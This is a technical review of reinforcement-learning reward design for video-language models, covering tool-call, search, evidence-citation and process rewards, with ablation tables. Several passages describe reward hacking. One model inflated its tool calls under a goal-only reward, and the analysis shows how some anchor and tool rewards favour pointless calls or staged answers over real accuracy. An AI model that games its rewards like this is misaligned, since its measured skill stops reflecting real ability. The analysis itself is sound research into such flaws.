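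The answer is always correct, but the video may not contain enough information to find it. A still lake, for example, looks the same forwards and backwards. The model may also solve the task without understanding what happens. In the swapping task, it can look for sudden jumps where clips meet. Three of the six possible swaps leave one join intact, and the position of that join identifies the swap. Swapping the first two clips, for instance, leaves only the join between the third and fourth intact. The other three swaps disrupt every join. In a continuous shot, a model that only detects jumps and guesses among those three when every join is disrupted would be right 67% of the time, compared with 17% for pure guessing. Removing a few seconds of video at every join would make this trick useless, because even the correct order would then contain jumps.

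In their combined version, Fang and colleagues gave the model an altered video and asked it to name the change and answer a normal question. Naming the change earned 0.5, the answer earned up to 1, and following the required format earned a separate reward. They then tested the model on unaltered videos. The table shows its average accuracy across six general tests of video understanding and reasoning.

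| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4% |
| SFT | 54.6% |
| SFT, then reward for naming the change | 56.3% |
| SFT, then reward for the answer | 57.7% |
| SFT, then both rewards | 59.4% |

Rewarding the model for naming alterations improved its ordinary answers even when those answers earned no reward, and adding this reward to the answer reward brought a further 1.7 points. Scores rose on all six tests, although one gained only 0.1. These are single training runs, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but the gains across all six tests make pure luck less likely. Raising the reward for naming the change to almost the value of a correct answer lowered the average again, so the weight needs some care.

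A simpler version worked about as well. The model trained for 500 steps only on naming alterations, then for 1,000 steps on normal questions with unaltered videos, and averaged 59.7%. Developers who already train with an answer reward can add this first stage without changing anything else.

The new reward may also limit some of the damage from answer rewards. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models invent or misread visual content, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61.8% before any of this training. Video-R1, trained on the same images and videos with ordinary answer rewards, scored 58.8%, while the model also trained to name alterations scored 61.4%.

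## Long videos: finding the evidence before answering

When a model receives a fixed number of frames, a longer video leaves wider gaps between them. Suppose the cooking video lasts an hour and adding the garlic takes five seconds. With 64 evenly spaced frames, there is one frame every 56 seconds and only about a 9% chance that one of them shows the garlic being added. With 512 frames, one every seven seconds, the chance is about 71%. It takes 720 frames to guarantee that at least one shows it.

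| Length of video | Chance that 64 frames show a 5-second event | With 512 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 53% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 9% | 71% |
| 44 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The last row is a real case, because two common tests ask questions about roughly 44 hours of footage from a wearable camera.

### Why the answer check weakens

All rollouts in a group normally share the same frames, so if those frames miss the event, the reward can only go to guesses and inferences. If a frame shows the garlic clearly, all the rollouts may be right, in which case the group gives no training signal. On a question like this, the model may therefore learn mostly from groups whose frames missed the event.

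Published scores are consistent with this. *VLX-VR* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracy by video length on MINERVA, a test with five options per question.

| Model | Below 5 min | 5 to 15 min | Above 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.9% | 66.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.8% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 48.3% | 41.5% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 40.9% | 33.7% | 28.3% |
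| VLX-VR | 76.7% | 78.7% | 80.9% |

The first four models are older, and all do worse on longer videos. If Claude picks each option equally often when it doesn't know the answer, lucky guesses make up 36% of its correct answers on the shortest videos and 63% on the longest. An answer reward computed from its responses to the longest videos would mostly reinforce lucky guesses. VLX-VR retrieves evidence step by step from a stored memory of the video, and its accuracy rises with length. It differs from the other models in many ways, but its scores show that accuracy doesn't have to fall as videos get longer.

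### Scattered evidence and incomplete labels

Some questions require evidence from several moments in a video. To say whether the cook used more garlic in the sauce than in the marinade, the model has to see both. If a question depends on three separate five-second events in an hour, 512 frames capture all three only about 36% of the time, and 64 frames almost never do.

Labels often mark fewer moments than a question involves. EgoLifeQA, one of the tests based on 44 hours of footage, gives one target time per question, although some questions are about habits that show up on several days. If a training set is labelled the same way and the reward depends on searching near the labelled time, a model gets no reward for finding the same habit on another day.

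The model may also be able to answer without searching the video. *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding subtitles raises Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on Video-MME from 59.9% to 68.4%. Its trained agent leads that model by 2.2 points without subtitles but by only 1.0 with them, presumably because the subtitles give away some of what the agent would otherwise have to find. General knowledge can have the same effect. *AdaVDR* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that combines video with web search, and discards every question that a large model answers correctly either without the video or with the video but no tools.

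A last problem arises when the model searches the video in steps, because a single reward then applies to a whole chain of decisions. Suppose an answer depends on five search decisions and the model gets each right 80% of the time. All five are right in 33% of rollouts. In the other 67%, an average of 3.5 decisions are still right, but an answer reward discourages all five equally.

### Agents that search

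The survey *Agentic Video Understanding* (Deng, Luo and Liu, 2026) defines a video agent as a system that tracks the evidence it has found and uses it to choose what to do next. It may look at another part of the video, check something again, or stop and answer. Most agents do this with tools, such as one that returns a segment at a higher frame rate or finds clips matching a text query.

ParaVT, the agent from Yang and colleagues, starts with an overview of up to 64 frames and can then request several segments at once. During training, copies of the same model each view up to 16 frames from one segment and return a written summary. Many earlier agents request one segment at a time, so a wrong first choice can mislead every later step. Restricting the trained model to one segment at a time lowered its average accuracy over six test scores from 60.9% to 59.4%. This comparison is biased towards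 parallel requests because the model was trained to use them.

With tools, a model can sample parts of a video more closely, but it has to find the right parts. Sixteen frames are enough to catch a five-second event in any segment up to 80 seconds long, but an hour contains 45 such segments. In its tests, ParaVT could request at most 15, so it has to work out from the overview where the garlic might be, for instance by noticing that the onions are already in the pan. A reward for the final answer gives little information about how well the model searched, so designers have tried to reward the search itself.

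### Paying for tool calls

The simplest method is to pay for using the tool. Yang and colleagues add three rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tool}}$$

The answer reward is exact match, tIoU or word overlap, depending on the question. The tool reward is for well-formed tool calls, whatever part of the video they request. The format reward adds small amounts for items such as a closed reasoning block and a complete answer block. With the published settings, these amounts can total 1.45, while a correct answer earns at most 1. A wrong answer in perfect format can therefore score higher than a correct one in poor format.

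The team needed these extra rewards because ordinary GRPO had failed. After SFT, the model made 2.5 tool calls per rollout, but within seven steps of GRPO it made almost none. Sampled responses were also often malformed, with unclosed blocks or calls written in a different syntax. Skipping the tool was probably safer, since the overview was enough to answer many questions and every call risked breaking the format.

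Their other remedy was to choose a random number of overview frames, between 4 and 64, for each question. In a ten-minute video, 64 frames show a five-second event 53% of the time, but four frames show it only 3% of the time. With so few frames, rollouts that look more closely have a better chance of being right than rollouts that don't. All the rollouts in a group still receive the same overview, so comparing them is fair.

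The table gives average accuracy over the same six test scores and the number of tool calls per rollout during training. The "full method" combines the tool reward, the varied frames and the stricter format reward.

| Training | Tool calls per rollout | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 56.7% |
| SFT | 2.50 | 59.7% |
| SFT, then ordinary GRPO | 0.02 | 59.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO with varied frames | 1.36 | 59.4% |
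| SFT, then full method without tool reward | 0.04 | 59.7% |
| SFT, then full method | 0.21 | 60.9% |

Without the tool reward, the model almost stopped calling the tool and lost 1.2 points. But more calls did not mean better answers, since varying the frames without the stricter format reward produced by far the most calls of any reinforcement learning run and the lowest accuracy. The differences are also small for single training runs, given that training the full method for longer moved individual test scores by one or two points in either direction.

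The finished model used its tool on at least 99.6% of questions in every test, usually requesting three or four segments at once. It did this even when it had subtitles and many questions could be answered without a closer look, so there is little sign that it learned when searching is necessary.

GRPO can make a tool reward encourage pointless calls. Suppose all eight rollouts answer correctly from the overview, and one also calls the tool. Their rewards then differ only by the tool bonus. After division by the standard deviation, the rollout that called the tool gets an advantage of +2.65, however small the bonus was. The tool reward therefore has its strongest effect on questions where no call was needed. Giving the bonus only for correct answers wouldn't help, because all eight answers are correct.

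Penalising every tool call has the opposite problem. Li and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for unnecessary steps, calls and tokens. A fixed penalty on every call would rightly favour rollouts that skip the tool when all the answers are right. But when all the answers are wrong, it would favour whichever rollout searched least, and on long videos those questions often need more searching.

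A tool reward also can't reinforce calls the model never makes. When Yang and colleagues trained the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has less built-in experience with tools, it made no calls in 520 training steps. Adding more examples of parallel calls to the SFT data improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy before reinforcement learning, but the model then made no tool calls during reinforcement learning. The team suggests it may have become good enough to answer without them.

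### Rewarding where the agent looks

A stricter reward checks whether the agent looked in the right place. *SCOUT* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward for very long recordings. Its agent is a language model with three tools, which search the recording by text, answer a question about a segment, or inspect a single frame. To teach the agent to recover from mistakes, the team inserted wrong searches into correct example sequences and had another model rewrite the next step to acknowledge the error. They trained the agent on about 8,000 sequences with supervised fine-tuning before starting reinforcement learning.

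At each turn $t$, the reward compares the place searched, $\hat I_t$, with the labelled intervals:

$$r_t = \max_{I}\, M(\hat I_t, I)$$

For a segment, $M$ is tIoU. For a single frame, it is 1 if the frame lies inside a labelled interval and 0 otherwise. The program then compares this reward with those of the other rollouts at the same turn, which gives a turn advantage $a_t$. It uses $a_t$ to scale the advantage $A$ that the rollout earned for its final answer and format:

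$$A_t = A\,\big(1 + \text{sign}(A)\tanh(a_t)\big)$$

The factor in brackets is never negative, so a good search can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer but can't turn it into a reward.

A gated reward also gives the answer priority, by counting the evidence only if some condition holds, typically that the final answer is correct. Video-MTR, an agent that retrieves frames over several turns, uses a gated reward. The table compares these approaches on four rollouts with one search each, covering every combination of right or wrong place searched and right or wrong answer. In the second and third rows, a correct answer is worth 1 and searching the right place is worth 0.5.

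| Reward | Right place, right answer | Wrong place, right answer | Right place, wrong answer | Wrong place, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Evidence added | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Evidence gated by the answer | +1.35 | +0.58 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| SCOUT | +1.76 | +0.24 | −0.24 | −1.76 |

The gate stops a model from earning reward by searching well and never answering, but it treats a good search with a wrong answer the same as a bad search. SCOUT's formula distinguishes the two, but it gives no signal when all four answers are wrong and the format is equally good, because $A$ is then 0 for every rollout and multiplying it by anything still gives 0. The gated reward gives no signal in that case either, whereas adding the evidence reward still favours the rollouts that searched the right place. Groups with only wrong answers are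 likely to be common in very long videos, at least when the questions aren't multiple choice.

Overlap with a labelled interval is also an imperfect measure of a good search. Searching a whole hour that contains a 30-second event might be a sensible first step, but it has a tIoU of only 0.008, while a lucky one-minute segment around the event scores 0.5. The formula takes the best match among the labelled intervals, so an agent that returns to the same moment every turn gets the same credit each time, even if the question needs evidence from two other moments.

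Zhong and colleagues tested the turn reward on the long videos in Video-MME, which last 30 to 60 minutes, and on the two tests with 44 hours of footage.

| Training | Video-MME, long | EgoLifeQA | Ego-R1 Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.8% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO without turn reward | 61.2% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO with turn reward added | 61.4% | 48.0% | 47.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO with turn reward as multiplier | 63.0% | 47.6% | 49.0% |

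On EgoLifeQA, reinforcement learning without the turn reward did not improve on SFT, while either version of the turn reward added about four points. That fits the idea that answer rewards weaken as videos get longer. But on Ego-R1 Bench, which uses equally long footage, the version without a turn reward did best. The third column contradicts the paper's claim that removing the turn reward causes a clear and systematic loss. The gain on EgoLifeQA is 18 of 500 questions, so it would take several training runs to tell whether the multiplier works better than adding the reward.

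### Rewarding what a call finds

An agent can search the right place and still overlook the evidence. AdaVDR therefore rewards the agent for the information it obtains. Answering its questions requires both the video and the web. For example, the agent may have to identify a person who appears at a certain moment and then look up a fact about them. Each training question comes with a list of clues, meaning the people, objects and facts needed to answer it.

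Zhang and colleagues divide a rollout into segments, each consisting of the tool calls that lead up to one piece of information. A segment earns 1 if it obtains a correct clue that no earlier segment has found, and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies this reward by a necessity weight for each call, which is 1 if the current model can't get the information without the call and 0.5 if it can. The program tests this by skipping the call and asking the model directly, for example by giving it the whole video and asking who the person is.

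The program then divides the reward by the typical size of rewards for that type of tool, so that easy tools don't dominate, and scales it to match the answer advantages. It adds 0.3 times this scaled reward to the answer advantage, but only for the words that make up the tool call.

Suppose four calls of one type earn 1 (necessary), 0.5 (unnecessary), 0 and 0 (found nothing), and the answer advantages are all +1 or −1. The necessary call's advantage rises by 0.80 and the unnecessary call's by 0.40. In a rollout with a wrong answer, their advantages are then −0.20 and −0.60, compared with −1 for a call that found nothing. In a rollout with a correct answer, the unnecessary call gets +1.40, while the rest of the response gets +1. A weight of 0.5 therefore still rewards unnecessary calls, but less than necessary ones.

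Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the reward one at a time and tested the results on VideoDR and on VDR-EE, their own 250-question test.

| Training | VideoDR | VDR-EE |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| SFT, then answer and format rewards | 53.0% | 48.8% |
| … with reward for new clues | 57.0% | 50.8% |
| … and adjustment by tool type | 59.0% | 52.0% |
| … and necessity weight | 66.0% | 55.2% |

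These are the largest gains from a search reward in any of the video systems here, and most of the improvement on VideoDR came from the necessity weight. Each step builds on the ones before, so the table doesn't show what the weight would achieve alone.

During reinforcement learning, the agent's total calls per question on VDR-EE rose from 9.8 to 12.3, mainly because visits to web pages rose from 0.6 to 3.4. Calls that locate something in the video fell from 3.2 to 2.2. The paper attributes the extra retrieval to a reward for finding supporting evidence, which is plausible given the higher accuracy. But every call in a successful segment can earn credit, so an agent that visits three pages when one would be enough may be rewarded for all three. Comparing accuracy with and without the extra visits would show whether they help.

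The clearest example of pointless calls comes from work on still images. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, have a teacher model write down the $N$ pieces of evidence that each question needs, with a goal and a suitable tool for each. A judge model then checks every call in two ways. It decides whether the agent's stated purpose matches a goal, and whether its next reasoning step contains the required information. The reward is

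$$R = \frac{1}{N}\Big((1-\lambda_g)H_{\text{info}} + \lambda_g H_{\text{goal}} - \lambda_g M - \lambda_d D\Big)$$

Here $H_{\text{info}}$ and $H_{\text{goal}}$ are the numbers of pieces of information found and goals pursued, $M$ is the number of calls that match no goal, and $D$ is the number of repeated calls for the same goal. With two goals and the illustrative values $\lambda_g = 0.5$ and $\lambda_d = 0.25$, an agent that finds both pieces of information in two calls earns 1. Adding three repeated calls reduces this to 0.63, while adding three irrelevant calls reduces it to 0.25. An agent that states the right goals but finds nothing still earns 0.5.

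When Long and colleagues rewarded only the stated goals, the model exploited that last weakness. It averaged 5.36 calls per question, compared with 1.55 under the full reward, and its accuracy on questions that require searching fell to 34.6%, compared with 59.4%. A model trained on answers and format alone made 3.11 calls and reached almost the same overall accuracy as the full method, 69.6% against 69.7%. That run used a different training set, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the process reward mainly reduced the number of calls.

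Applied to long video, this could penalise good searches. If the teacher lists one moment when the cook adds garlic and the agent finds another, a strict judge could count the search as irrelevant. Goals written as "find a moment when the cook adds garlic" would avoid this problem better than goals that name a time.

### Choosing questions instead of rewarding calls

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, argue against all rewards for tool use. They point to earlier audits of image agents, which found that models could answer many tool-assisted questions without tools and that the tool's output often left the answer unchanged. In their view, a better choice of training questions makes tool rewards unnecessary. If the reward depends only on correctness, the benefit of a call at a given point is

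$$\Delta = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{call}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no call})$$

Training then favours a call exactly when it makes a correct answer more likely. This works only if the training set contains enough questions where making a call affects whether the answer is correct.

To find them, the team stops a rollout just before its first tool call, or before the answer if there is none. The model then continues four times with the tool's output and four times without it. If the output raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, the question counts as repairable. If it lowers the rate by that much and no other tool helps, the question counts as harmful, and training on it teaches the model when not to look. The team puts the remaining questions into three groups: those the model always gets right, those it almost never gets right, and those that depend more on reasoning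 than on looking. It drops the questions the model always gets right and starts reinforcement learning with 50% repairable, 25% harmful, 10% reasoning and 15% hard questions. Every 100 steps, it measures the effect of looking again and adjusts the mixture, which adds less than 4% overhead to generating rollouts.

Starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this method averaged 82.6% on six visual perception tests, compared with 78.8% for ordinary GRPO. The model called a tool on 45% of questions, and changing only the initial mixture greatly affected how often it did so.

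| Change to the initial mixture | Questions with a tool call | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 82.6% |
| No repairable questions | 1.2% | 76.6% |
| Four times the weight on repairable questions | 98.1% | 81.2% |
| No harmful questions | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Four times the weight on harmful questions | 6.9% | 77.3% |

The reward was the same in every row, so the choice of questions alone can make a model call its tools almost always or almost never. This result supports the paper's main argument, but it also shows that dropping the tool reward isn't enough to prevent pointless calls. The method still depends on SFT examples in which a tool corrects a mistake. Without them, the model called a tool on only 3.8% of questions after reinforcement learning.

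All of these tests used still images, and Cui and colleagues did not train a model with a tool reward on the same data. The evidence from video so far suggests the opposite conclusion.

| System | Reward removed | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaVT, Yang and colleagues | Tool calls | 59.7% | 60.9% |
| SCOUT, Zhong and colleagues | Place searched | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| AdaVDR on VDR-EE, Zhang and colleagues | Clues found | 48.8% | 55.2% |

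(The first two rows are averages over the six and three test scores given above.) The differences for ParaVT and SCOUT are too small to draw strong conclusions from. AdaVDR is the more serious challenge, because answer and format rewards added less than a point to SFT even though its training questions had already passed a filter for needing both the video and tools. But that filter only removed questions that a much larger model could answer without tools. It didn't check whether using the tools led the trained model to the right answer, so many of the remaining questions may have been too hard to learn from.

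A designer with labelled intervals could test the alternative on long video with fairly little compute. For each question, the model answers several times from the overview alone and several times with the labelled segment added. The designer then trains on the questions where adding the segment makes a large difference. This also removes most questions that the model can answer from subtitles or general knowledge. If the segment doesn't help, the label may be wrong or incomplete.

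Four answers of each kind are too few for multiple choice. If the model guesses among four options every time, the segment will appear to raise its success rate by at least 50 percentage points in about 10% of cases. With eight answers of each kind, this falls to 2%. Training on the selected questions twice, once rewarding only correctness and once also rewarding new evidence, would provide the direct comparison that both sides lack.

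## Rewarding reasoning and evidence

Most video models trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reward based only on the answer reinforces this text without checking it. Designers can also reward the reasoning, for instance by checking whether it cites the right moment in the video. This takes extra labels or computing time, so it makes sense to find out first whether the reasoning improves the answers.

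### When written reasoning helps

*VideoAuto-R1* re-tested three earlier models, all based on Qwen2.5-VL. Each model answered twice from the same frames, once directly and once after its usual reasoning. The scores are in percent.

| Model | Response | Tokens | Video-MME | LongVideoBench | MMVU | VideoMMMU | Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Direct | 10 | 66.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 52.9 |
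| Video-R1 | Direct | 18 | 64.6 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 51.4 | 42.0 |
| Video-R1 | Reasoning | 386 | 64.3 | 59.4 | 65.4 | 52.4 | 34.9 |
| Time-R1 | Direct | 9 | 65.9 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Time-R1 | Reasoning | 138 | 63.8 | 58.3 | 64.7 | 54.1 | 58.8 |
| VideoChat-R1 | Direct | 4 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 52.3 | 58.5 |
| VideoChat-R1 | Reasoning | 126 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 65.4 | 55.7 | 59.9 |

Reasoning lowered all three models' scores on Video-MME, LongVideoBench and MMVU, though several of the losses are tiny. It raised all three scores on VideoMMMU. The questions that models solved only with reasoning were typically about mathematics or physics, such as a derivation on a blackboard, where the picture is clear and the answer takes several steps of deduction. All three models were trained to reason, so the comparison should, if anything, favour reasoning. On the first three tests, none of them beat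 the original Qwen2.5-VL, with or without reasoning.

*Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (Zhong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares direct answers with answers that include a short rationale, before and after GRPO. The table shows average scores on six tests of general and long-video understanding and on three tests with more complex questions.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Response | Six general and long-video tests | Three complex tests |
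|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | 52.2% | 44.8% |
| None | Short rationale | 48.1% | 39.6% |
| GRPO | Direct | 54.3% | 46.9% |
| GRPO | Short rationale | 53.8% | 48.4% |
| SFT and GRPO (Video-R1) | Long reasoning | 52.7% | 47.2% |

After GRPO, the short rationale raised scores by 1.5 points on the complex questions and lowered them by half a point on the others. Long reasoning did worse than the short rationale on both groups and took about seven times as long to produce. The untrained model reasons badly (second row), so using it as the baseline makes the gain from training look larger. Over all nine tests, the gain is almost seven points against that baseline but only 2.2 against direct answers.

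Giving the model more frames helped more than having it write more words. Zhong and colleagues compressed the frames so that the model could receive 96 instead of 16 for a similar amount of computing, which raised its average score over all nine tests from 52.0% to 54.3%. In one of their examples, a video shows the estimated value of the marketing industry in a single frame. Video-R1, which didn't receive that frame, wrote 668 words and picked the largest option, which was wrong.

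For temporal grounding, *TimeLens* trained the same model in five ways and measured mIoU on its corrected test sets. A training time of 1.0 is about four hours on eight GPUs.

| Training | Time | Charades-STA | ActivityNet | QVHighlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 32,000 examples | 1.0 | 47.4% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 2.4 | 48.6% | 39.7% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 1.9 | 42.7% | 41.2% | 57.8% |
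| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 1.0 | 48.3% | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning without reasoning | 2.9 | 50.1% | 42.7% | 55.9% |

Training without reasoning took about half as long as training with it. It scored clearly higher on Charades-STA, higher by a smaller margin on ActivityNet, and slightly lower on QVHighlights. It also beat SFT on all three test sets when both had the same training time, a factor earlier comparisons had not controlled for. Adding SFT before this training nearly tripled the total time and raised the average score by 0.2 points.

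Finding an event or recognising an object mostly requires looking, and writing out reasoning gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Reasoning is more likely to be worth rewarding when the questions need deduction or when a person will check the answer against the video. That person needs the cited times to be right, and a reward based only on the answer doesn't test them.

### Rewarding the times a model cites

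*TimeThink* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to cite a time interval at each step of its reasoning. The reward for each citation is its highest tIoU with any labelled evidence interval. SCOUT rewards the segments an agent searches in the same way, but a search adds new frames to the model's input, while a citation adds only text.

The ground truth for each question is a set of evidence intervals. To create them, Li and colleagues split each video at its shot boundaries and had Qwen3-VL-235B rate each shot's relevance to the question and its answer from 0 to 10. Shots that scored above a threshold became the evidence. They labeled about 20,000 questions this way. Because the labels cover whole shots, they can't mark a shorter moment within one. If the garlic goes in between seconds 40 and 50 of a shot that runs from 30 to 70, citing the exact moment earns 0.25, while citing the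 whole shot earns 1.

The program computes a step advantage $a_k$ for each citation by comparing its reward with those of all other citations in the group. The words of that citation's reasoning step get the advantage $A + 0.5\,a_k$, where $A$ is the usual advantage for answer and format. The words of the answer get only $A$.

Suppose the question is what the cook adds after the onions, and the labelled evidence is the interval from 40 to 50. Four rollouts each cite one interval.

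| Answer and citation | Outcome reward | Evidence reward | Advantage of answer | Advantage of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic, 38 to 48 s | 1 | 0.67 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Garlic, 300 to 310 s | 1 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Wine, 38 to 48 s | 0 | 0.67 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Wine, 300 to 310 s | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

An outcome reward alone gives the two garlic rollouts the same score. The evidence reward separates them, but the citation of second 300 still has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. Training also makes the correct citation in the third row less likely. In this group, the evidence weight would have to exceed 1 to reverse either effect.

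If all four answers were right, $A$ would be 0, and the reasoning's advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 would depend only on the evidence. The evidence reward therefore corrects citations most reliably on questions that the model always answers correctly, which the usual filter removes. A designer who adds this reward should keep some of those questions.

In the ablation, Li and colleagues also tried giving a reward of 1 for any overlap above a threshold, and averaging the overlap with all evidence intervals instead of taking the highest.

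| Reward | Charades-STA, mIoU | Video-MME | MLVU | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 49.3% | 63.9% | 64.2% | 49.6% |
| … and citations, all or nothing | 51.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 50.5% |
| … and citations, average overlap | 52.9% | 64.2% | 65.9% | 51.2% |
| … and citations, best overlap | 54.3% | 64.4% | 66.7% | 51.7% |

Both alternatives did better than the answer reward on at least three of the four tests, so the scores don't support the paper's claim that severe reward hacking caused their weaker results. A milder explanation fits the averaging variant. Suppose two adjoining ten-second shots are labelled as evidence. Citing one of them exactly gives an average overlap of 0.5, and so does citing both as one long interval, so the reward doesn't favor the more precise citation. Under the best-overlap rule, the same citations score 1 and 0.5.

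The gain on Charades-STA is large, but the gain on general questions depends on the baseline. Over seven tests of reasoning and general understanding, the full method averaged 60.2%, compared with 58.6% for GRPO with ordinary rewards and 59.8% for Qwen2.5-VL before any of this training. Most of the 1.6-point gain over GRPO therefore makes up for a loss that ordinary training had caused.

### Anchors that have to improve

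TAR, the method from Guo and colleagues that introduced soft IoU, needs no evidence labels beyond the true interval, because its task is temporal grounding. The model writes several guesses, called anchors, in the course of its reasoning, and the last one is its answer. If $S_i$ is the soft IoU of anchor $i$, $n$ the number of anchors and $n^*$ the number the designer wants, the anchor reward is

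$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,S_i + \sum_{i=2}^{n}\delta_i - 5\,(n-n^*)^2$$

Later anchors have more weight. $\delta_i$ is +1 if an anchor is better than the one before it and −1 otherwise. The final answer also receives a separate soft IoU reward.

Suppose the designer wants three anchors and the garlic goes in between seconds 40 and 50.

| Anchors, in order | Anchor reward | With answer reward |
|---|---|---|
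| 40–50, 40–50, 40–50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0–100, 30–60, 38–48 | 4.77 | 5.43 |
| 38–50, 39–50, 40–50 | 7.65 | 8.65 |

The model in the first row is right from the start but receives the lowest reward, because repeating a perfect guess counts as two failures to improve. The model in the second row starts with a vague guess and ends with an imprecise one, yet receives a higher reward. The highest reward goes to a model that can already locate the interval but starts slightly off and approaches it in small steps. Setting $\delta_i$ to 0 when an anchor is unchanged would reduce this incentive, and giving full credit to any anchor that scores above, say, 0.9 would remove most of what remains.

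Guo and colleagues argue that the anchors make the model look at the video again, because the model can't improve a guess from the text alone. They report that the anchors improved in 92.1% of 3,720 test queries. But the formula rewards improvement however it comes about, and the model had also learned the pattern by imitation. Qwen2.5-VL failed to write valid anchors in up to 76% of samples, so the team collected 186,000 responses from a short reinforcement learning run and used 30,000 of them, in which accuracy rose from anchor to anchor, for supervised fine-tuning. Measuring how much the model attends to the video frames before it writes each new anchor would test their argument more directly.

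The ablation used Charades-STA.

| Parts of the anchor reward | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.1% |
| Accuracy and improvement | 41.1% |
| Accuracy and number of anchors | 58.5% |
| All three | 61.1% |
| No anchors, soft IoU for the answer only | 60.0% |

The penalty on the number of anchors matters most. Without it, the model wrote far too many anchors, because ten with an overlap of 0.67 would receive an accuracy reward of almost 37, compared with 4 for three such anchors. The complete anchor reward improved performance by 1.1 points over using no anchors, and by 0.5 points with a smaller model. These gains are modest given the extra round of data collection and SFT.

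### Judging a step by what follows

For many questions there is no interval to compare a reasoning step with. Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, estimate a step's value by letting the model finish the problem from that point several times. If $M$ continuations follow step $i$, its value is the share that reach the stored answer:

$$c_i = \frac{\text{number of correct continuations}}{M}$$

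The process reward is the average of $c_i$ over at most six steps, with $M = 4$. It requires no ground truth beyond the final answer. If the average falls below 0.5, the rollout receives neither the process reward nor the small bonus otherwise given for longer chains of reasoning.

This can expose a lucky guess. Suppose a model chooses among four options. In one rollout, it identifies the garlic in its second step, and its four steps have values of 0.25, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.81. In another, it rambles for three steps and then guesses garlic. The values are then 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.44, so this rollout earns nothing. An outcome reward gives both rollouts 1.

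But a step's value depends on whether it leads to the stored answer, whatever the reason. If a rollout opens with "the cook adds garlic at 300 seconds", nearly all continuations will answer garlic, and the false step will score close to 1. A rollout that guesses correctly in its first sentence can earn the maximum, while one that first describes the scene and then finds the evidence earns less. The reward thus encourages the model to commit to an answer early, and later steps then have little effect on it.

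Wu and colleagues first used SFT to teach Qwen3-VL-8B to mark its steps, then trained it on 1,250 questions. The average covers four tests, including VideoMathQA, which asks mathematical questions about videos.

| Training | Average | VideoMathQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 25.2% |
| SFT | 53.8% | 23.6% |
| SFT, then answer reward | 57.6% | 27.9% |
| SFT, then answer and process rewards | 57.9% | 27.9% |
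| SFT, then process reward only | 59.7% | 31.7% |

The largest gain is on mathematical questions, where one would expect reasoning to matter most. But the comparison doesn't account for the extra compute. With four rollouts per question, the process reward can require $4 \times 6 \times 4 = 96$ continuations that the answer reward doesn't need. Training with the answer reward and far larger groups might have closed part of the gap. Four continuations also give a noisy estimate of a step's value. If the model succeeds from a step half the time, the step gets a value of 0 or 1 in one case out of eight.

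### Rewarding frame numbers without evidence labels

RLER is cheaper still. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason*, have the model list the numbers of its key frames and reward the list if the answer and the format are correct. With $K$ valid frame numbers and $E$ invalid ones, the score is

$$s = \frac{K - E}{1 + K}$$

with negative values set to 0. A frame number is valid if it exists and isn't a duplicate. There are no evidence labels, so the program can't tell whether the frame shows garlic or a closed cupboard. Training videos have 16 frames. A model that cites the one decisive frame scores 0.5, and a model that lists all 16 scores 0.94. For the rollout that answers garlic but cites the wrong part of the video, the reward is the same as for a correct citation of equal length.

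The total reward also favours medium-length reasoning. The length score peaks at 544 tokens and has a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for a correct answer. Correctness still matters more than these weights suggest, because wrong answers get no length or frame reward. But a correct response with 100 tokens of reasoning loses nearly all of the 0.3, which is hard to justify given how well short rationales did in the tests above.

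Removing the frame reward lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 41.0% on VSI-Bench and from 54.2% to 52.1% on VideoMMMU. In these tests, the model sampled about three responses per question and chose an answer by a weighted vote, with the frame score as part of the weight. Accuracy may have fallen because the vote worked less well, so the drop doesn't prove that the reward led the model to better evidence.

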